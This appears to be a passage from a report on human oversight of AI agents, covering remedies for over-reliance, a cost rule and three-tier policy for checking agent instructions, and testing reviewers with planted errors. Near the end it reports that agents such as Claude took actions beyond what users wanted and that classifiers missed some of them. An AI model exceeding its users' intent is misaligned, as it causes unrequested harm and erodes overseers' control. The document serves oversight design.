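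Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Rotation could plausibly help because a new reviewer starts without the fatigue of having just approved 50 requests, though they may know less about the system. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment that tests either proposal on people who oversee agents.

The table groups the remedies by what researchers have tested them on. "Agents" includes simulated agents and AI-written plans, and "other automation" includes chatbots.

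| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| **Tested on agents** | |
| Stating an action's combined effect | Unsafe approvals of 24%, against 55% with a short description; uncertain gain over a full log (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions or possible failures | No significant reduction in over-reliance compared with a plain button (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| Permission rules written in advance | Let through 60% of excessive actions, against 40% with approval of each action (Yan) |
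| Seeing the results of one's own checks | More silent defects resolved in the next round, with no comparison group (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| **Tested on other automation** | |
| Choosing first, requesting advice or waiting for it | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64%; no overall gain in accuracy (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Less over-reliance in the hardest mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
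| Stated confidence as a percentage | No better than an explanation alone (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| First-person expressions of doubt | Less agreement and higher accuracy (Kim and colleagues, 2024) |
| General warnings | Weak and mixed effects (Blanchard and colleagues) |
| Descriptions of where the system fails | Better error detection in three kinds of task (Blanchard and colleagues) |
| Experiencing failures during training | More thorough checking; unknown duration (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) |
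| **Only proposed** | |
| Predicting an instruction's effect before seeing the calculated one | Untested in this form |
| Stating what would have changed the decision | Illustrative cases only (Lumbroso) |
| Reviewer rotation and fatigue training | Untested on people overseeing agents (Mitchell and colleagues) |

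## Choosing which instructions to check and testing the reviewers

Most remedies that help people catch errors take time, so a company can't apply them to every instruction. If it tries, reviewers have less time for each one and probably miss more errors. To choose which instructions to check, the company needs a rough idea of how much harm a wrong instruction would do and how many errors its reviewers catch.

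### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is the comparison used earlier to explain the maze results, except that *d* replaces *q* as the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* and *c* are now the company's losses and costs instead of the employee's. As before, *p* is the chance that the instruction is wrong.

Suppose 2% of instructions are wrong, and a check catches 40% of errors and costs $15 in staff time. The check then prevents a mistake in 0.8% of cases, so it pays only if a mistake would cost more than $15 / 0.008 = $1,875. If the check caught 80% of errors, the threshold would halve to about $938.

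False alarms raise the threshold. If reviewers reject one in ten correct instructions, and each rejection causes a delay that costs $50, the average check costs another $4.90 and the threshold rises to about $2,490.

The same figures, leaving out false alarms, show what happens if a company checks everything. Suppose its agents give 1,000 instructions a month.

| Loss if the instruction is wrong | Instructions a month | Cost of checking them | Expected loss avoided |
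|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900 | $13,500 | $720 |
| $2,000 | 90 | $1,350 | $1,440 |
| $100,000 | 10 | $150 | $8,000 |

Checking all 1,000 instructions costs $15,000 and avoids $10,160 in losses. Checking only the 100 most dangerous costs $1,500 and avoids $9,440. The estimate for checking everything is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers stay equally careful with ten times the work. If their catch rate fell to 10%, checking everything would avoid only $2,540.

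### Where the rule misleads

Companies rarely know *p*. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an agent that has made no errors in 50 instructions could still have a true error rate of 6%, but the rate could also be 0.5%. The threshold would be $625 at 6% and $7,500 at 0.5%.

Errors also cluster, because one outdated page can produce the same wrong answer for everybody who asks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 instructions concern permissions, and 11% of those are wrong because the company has just replaced its permissions system. If 1% of the other 900 are wrong, the overall error rate is still 2%, but the threshold is about $340 for permissions and $3,750 for everything else. Finding an error is also more valuable when errors cluster, because whoever finds it can trace it to the page and prevent the rest.

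The result depends mostly on whether $100,000 was a good guess, because ten instructions with rare, large losses account for almost 80% of the avoided loss in the table. A company that has never had a serious data exposure has no record of its own to base that guess on. It may also reasonably pay more than the rule suggests to avoid a loss it could not survive.

Finally, *d* should count only errors that the company's other controls would miss. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, about 5%, so their overall refusal rate of 13.6% would exaggerate what they add to a system that already has the classifier.

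### Whether it is reasonable to follow an agent unchecked

Many people who skip checks have reasons. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily when the stakes were low. Another knowingly skipped checks and attributed this to a lack of discipline, not a lack of awareness.

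By the cost rule, these users are mostly right. The stakes correspond to *L*, their confidence is an estimate of *p*, and having less time raises *c*. Only their interest in the task isn't part of the rule. In the example above, 900 of the 1,000 instructions aren't worth checking, so an employee who follows one of them without checking it may be using time well.

The main weakness is that the employee may misjudge the stakes. The administrator who received the billing command could easily have thought it affected only one report, but it opened customers' bank details to 60 accounts. Skipping the full check is reasonable only after somebody has looked at what the instruction could affect. This takes much less work than verifying the whole instruction, and software can often do part of it.

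### A policy with three tiers

Employees can't estimate four quantities every time they read a forum post. The company can do the arithmetic in advance and sort instructions using three simpler questions:

- Reversibility: can somebody undo the change completely?
- Reach: whose work or data does it affect?
- Novelty: is this kind of instruction new to the agent, the employee or the system?

Reversibility and reach give a rough idea of *L*. Novelty matters because the agent's past record is a poor guide to *p* on a task it has not done before.

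| Tier | Instructions | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy to undo, familiar, and limited to the employee's own work | A formula for the employee's own copy of a spreadsheet | None, apart from occasional audits |
| Middle | Easy to undo, but affects close colleagues | A rule that sorts mail in a team's shared inbox | The employee checks the source and scope first |
| High | Hard to undo, or affects customers, outsiders or many colleagues | Deleting old backups | A second person checks independently first |

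A new kind of instruction moves up one tier, so a spreadsheet formula from an agent the company installed yesterday would go in the middle tier. If employees can't tell which tier applies, they should use the higher one.

Confirming only permission changes and data exports, as in the earlier example, would have missed the instruction to delete backups. This policy covers that instruction because nobody can restore a deleted backup. The billing command also belongs in the high tier, because removing the access later does not recall copies already made.

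Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions in a similar way. The agent can read files without approval, and it can edit files inside the project because people can review those edits through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer lets Claude Code write all his code without approving each step, but he goes back to reviewing its work himself when it affects other teams, such as when it reviews a pull request on his behalf.

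The high tier may be fairly small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending messages to people outside the organisation. Instructions to employees could be riskier on average than the agents' own actions, because employees often have access rights that agents lack.

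The company still needs to audit low-tier instructions to learn how often they are wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling the logs of automated decisions, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example. A 2% sample of the 900 low-tier instructions issued each month would give 18 a month, or 216 a year. If a careful auditor found no errors in those 216, the true error rate could still be about 1.4%.

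If the audits find many errors, the company should fix the agent or its documents before adding reviewers. The EDPS similarly advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can't learn *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, from its ordinary records, because those records leave out the errors nobody noticed. It can estimate *d* with planted errors, which are known mistakes it puts in front of reviewers. If reviewers stop 40 out of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is 40%.

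Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to 1% to 4% of the bags a screener sees. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

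Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took about 100 projections per screener, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90% of them. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

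The required numbers grow quickly because each additional projection adds less. The Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport's data well, predicts the reliability *r*₂ of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to only about 0.82.

Most offices could not collect enough data to score individuals. An employee who receives 60 agent-written instructions a month, 3% of them planted, would take more than four and a half years to see 100 planted errors. A company can estimate the catch rate of a whole team much sooner. The margin of error for *n* planted errors is about

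1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*)

If the team catches about 40% of the planted errors, the margin of error is 10 percentage points either way with 92 errors and 21 points with 20. With 92, the catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%, so the threshold loss in the earlier example would be between $1,500 and $2,500, which is precise enough to set tiers. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the company should spread the errors over many people and many kinds of mistake.

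The airport scores predicted performance with real objects. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will find.

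Planted errors can exaggerate the catch rate by much more than this. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated checker on answers a language model drew from databases. The checker withheld at least 70% of every kind of planted error, and all of some kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. People may not show the same gap, but anyone who plants errors will tend to choose mistakes they already know how to look for. If a company believed its reviewers caught 80% of errors when they caught 43.7%, it would set its threshold at $938 instead of about $1,716.

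The agent's own past mistakes are the best material for testing reviewers. The tests should include missing steps as well as wrong ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and the seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. An agent's instruction might, for example, leave out the final step of removing temporary access.

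Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of threats, and employees could likewise learn to recognise a planted instruction by its unfamiliar account name. Changing one detail of a genuine instruction would avoid most of these clues.

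Planted errors that are easy to catch reveal little about reviewers' skill, even when they look real. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that screeners of cabin baggage caught so many of the projected threat images that their scores barely distinguished them. Scores were much more consistent with a harder set of images for checked baggage. Screeners also differed greatly in how often they raised false alarms. A reviewer who rejects every instruction catches every planted error, so the test also has to include correct instructions and count how many of them reviewers reject.

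Whoever runs the test must also decide beforehand what counts as finding an error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers have an hour to find planted errors in an agent-written paper. Because they describe the errors in their own words, the experiment needs a separate scoring guide to match their descriptions to the planted errors. In an office test, if the planted error is that a group includes contractors, a reviewer who says only "this looks risky" should not be counted as having found it.

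### Keeping planted instructions harmless

Unlike a projected gun, a planted instruction can do real damage if somebody follows it. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text of the permission request. That is harder when an employee types the command into another system. The employee's company could direct the instruction at a decoy table of invented records, or set up a policy check to block that exact command. If it can't stop the instruction before it takes effect, it should run the exercise on a copy of the system.

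Planting a wrong answer in a ticket sent to one person is safer than posting it on a forum, where people outside the exercise may copy it and another agent may later retrieve it as a source. The EDPS recommends simulating anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance.

Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. If 2% of real instructions are wrong and the company plants errors in another 3%, reviewers encounter errors more than twice as often as before. This should counteract the low-prevalence effect, which is one reason airports use projections. It also means the measured catch rate may not last after the exercise ends.

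Planted errors may make employees suspicious of the agent's correct instructions and resentful of an employer that tries to trick them. None of these studies measured either effect in an office. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the software was monitoring them, and a company could also tell employees that it plants errors, but not when. It should explain each planted error soon afterwards and avoid ranking employees on a few results.

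Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software added nothing to it. An employee who reports a suspicious instruction and learns that it wasn't a test could likewise assume the instruction is safe. The report should lead to a real check whether or not the instruction was a test.

*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), proposes a different kind of test called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with an AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether a reviewer who has noticed an error sticks to that judgement.

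### What other measures show

No settled test exists for whether human oversight works, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining a clear standard for effective oversight as a remaining challenge. Companies can easily count approvals, minutes spent on review, overrides and incidents, but none of these measures the share of faulty instructions that reviewers catch.

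| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | Whether they refuse the wrong instructions |
| Review time | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the text | Whether a longer review examined the right thing |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the outcome | Whether the reviewer or the agent was right |
| Incident count | Which noticed errors caused harm | Errors that nobody noticed |

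A high override rate can consist mostly of false alarms, so it isn't enough to show that reviewers are vigilant. Suppose 2% of 1,000 instructions are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. If they override 50 instructions in total, only eight of those overrides are correct, and the other 42 reject good instructions. The ICO recommends recording the reason for each override, which would let an auditor distinguish correct overrides from false alarms.

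Incident counts are too small to show whether review is improving. In the earlier example, the company's agents give 120 instructions a year that could each cause a $100,000 loss. If reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones, an average of 1.4 would get through each year, compared with about 2.2 if they catch 10%. One year's count could not distinguish these rates. At the 40% rate, about one year in four would pass without an incident.

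Review time is also ambiguous because it can include time spent fixing an error as well as finding it. Confidence ratings are a poor guide because a person who has missed an error has no reason to feel less sure, as in the programming experiment.

Most published measurements of agents' work in 2026 come from companies that sell the agents. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted at least once. These figures show how often the software intervenes, but not how many dangerous actions it stops.

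Anthropic has published both error rates needed to judge its classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the margin of error on the 17% is about ten percentage points.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the difference doesn't show how well either group's actions were reviewed.

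The experiment with paid testers comes closest to providing a published catch rate for people who review an agent. No organisation appears to have published a catch rate for instructions that employees carry out themselves.
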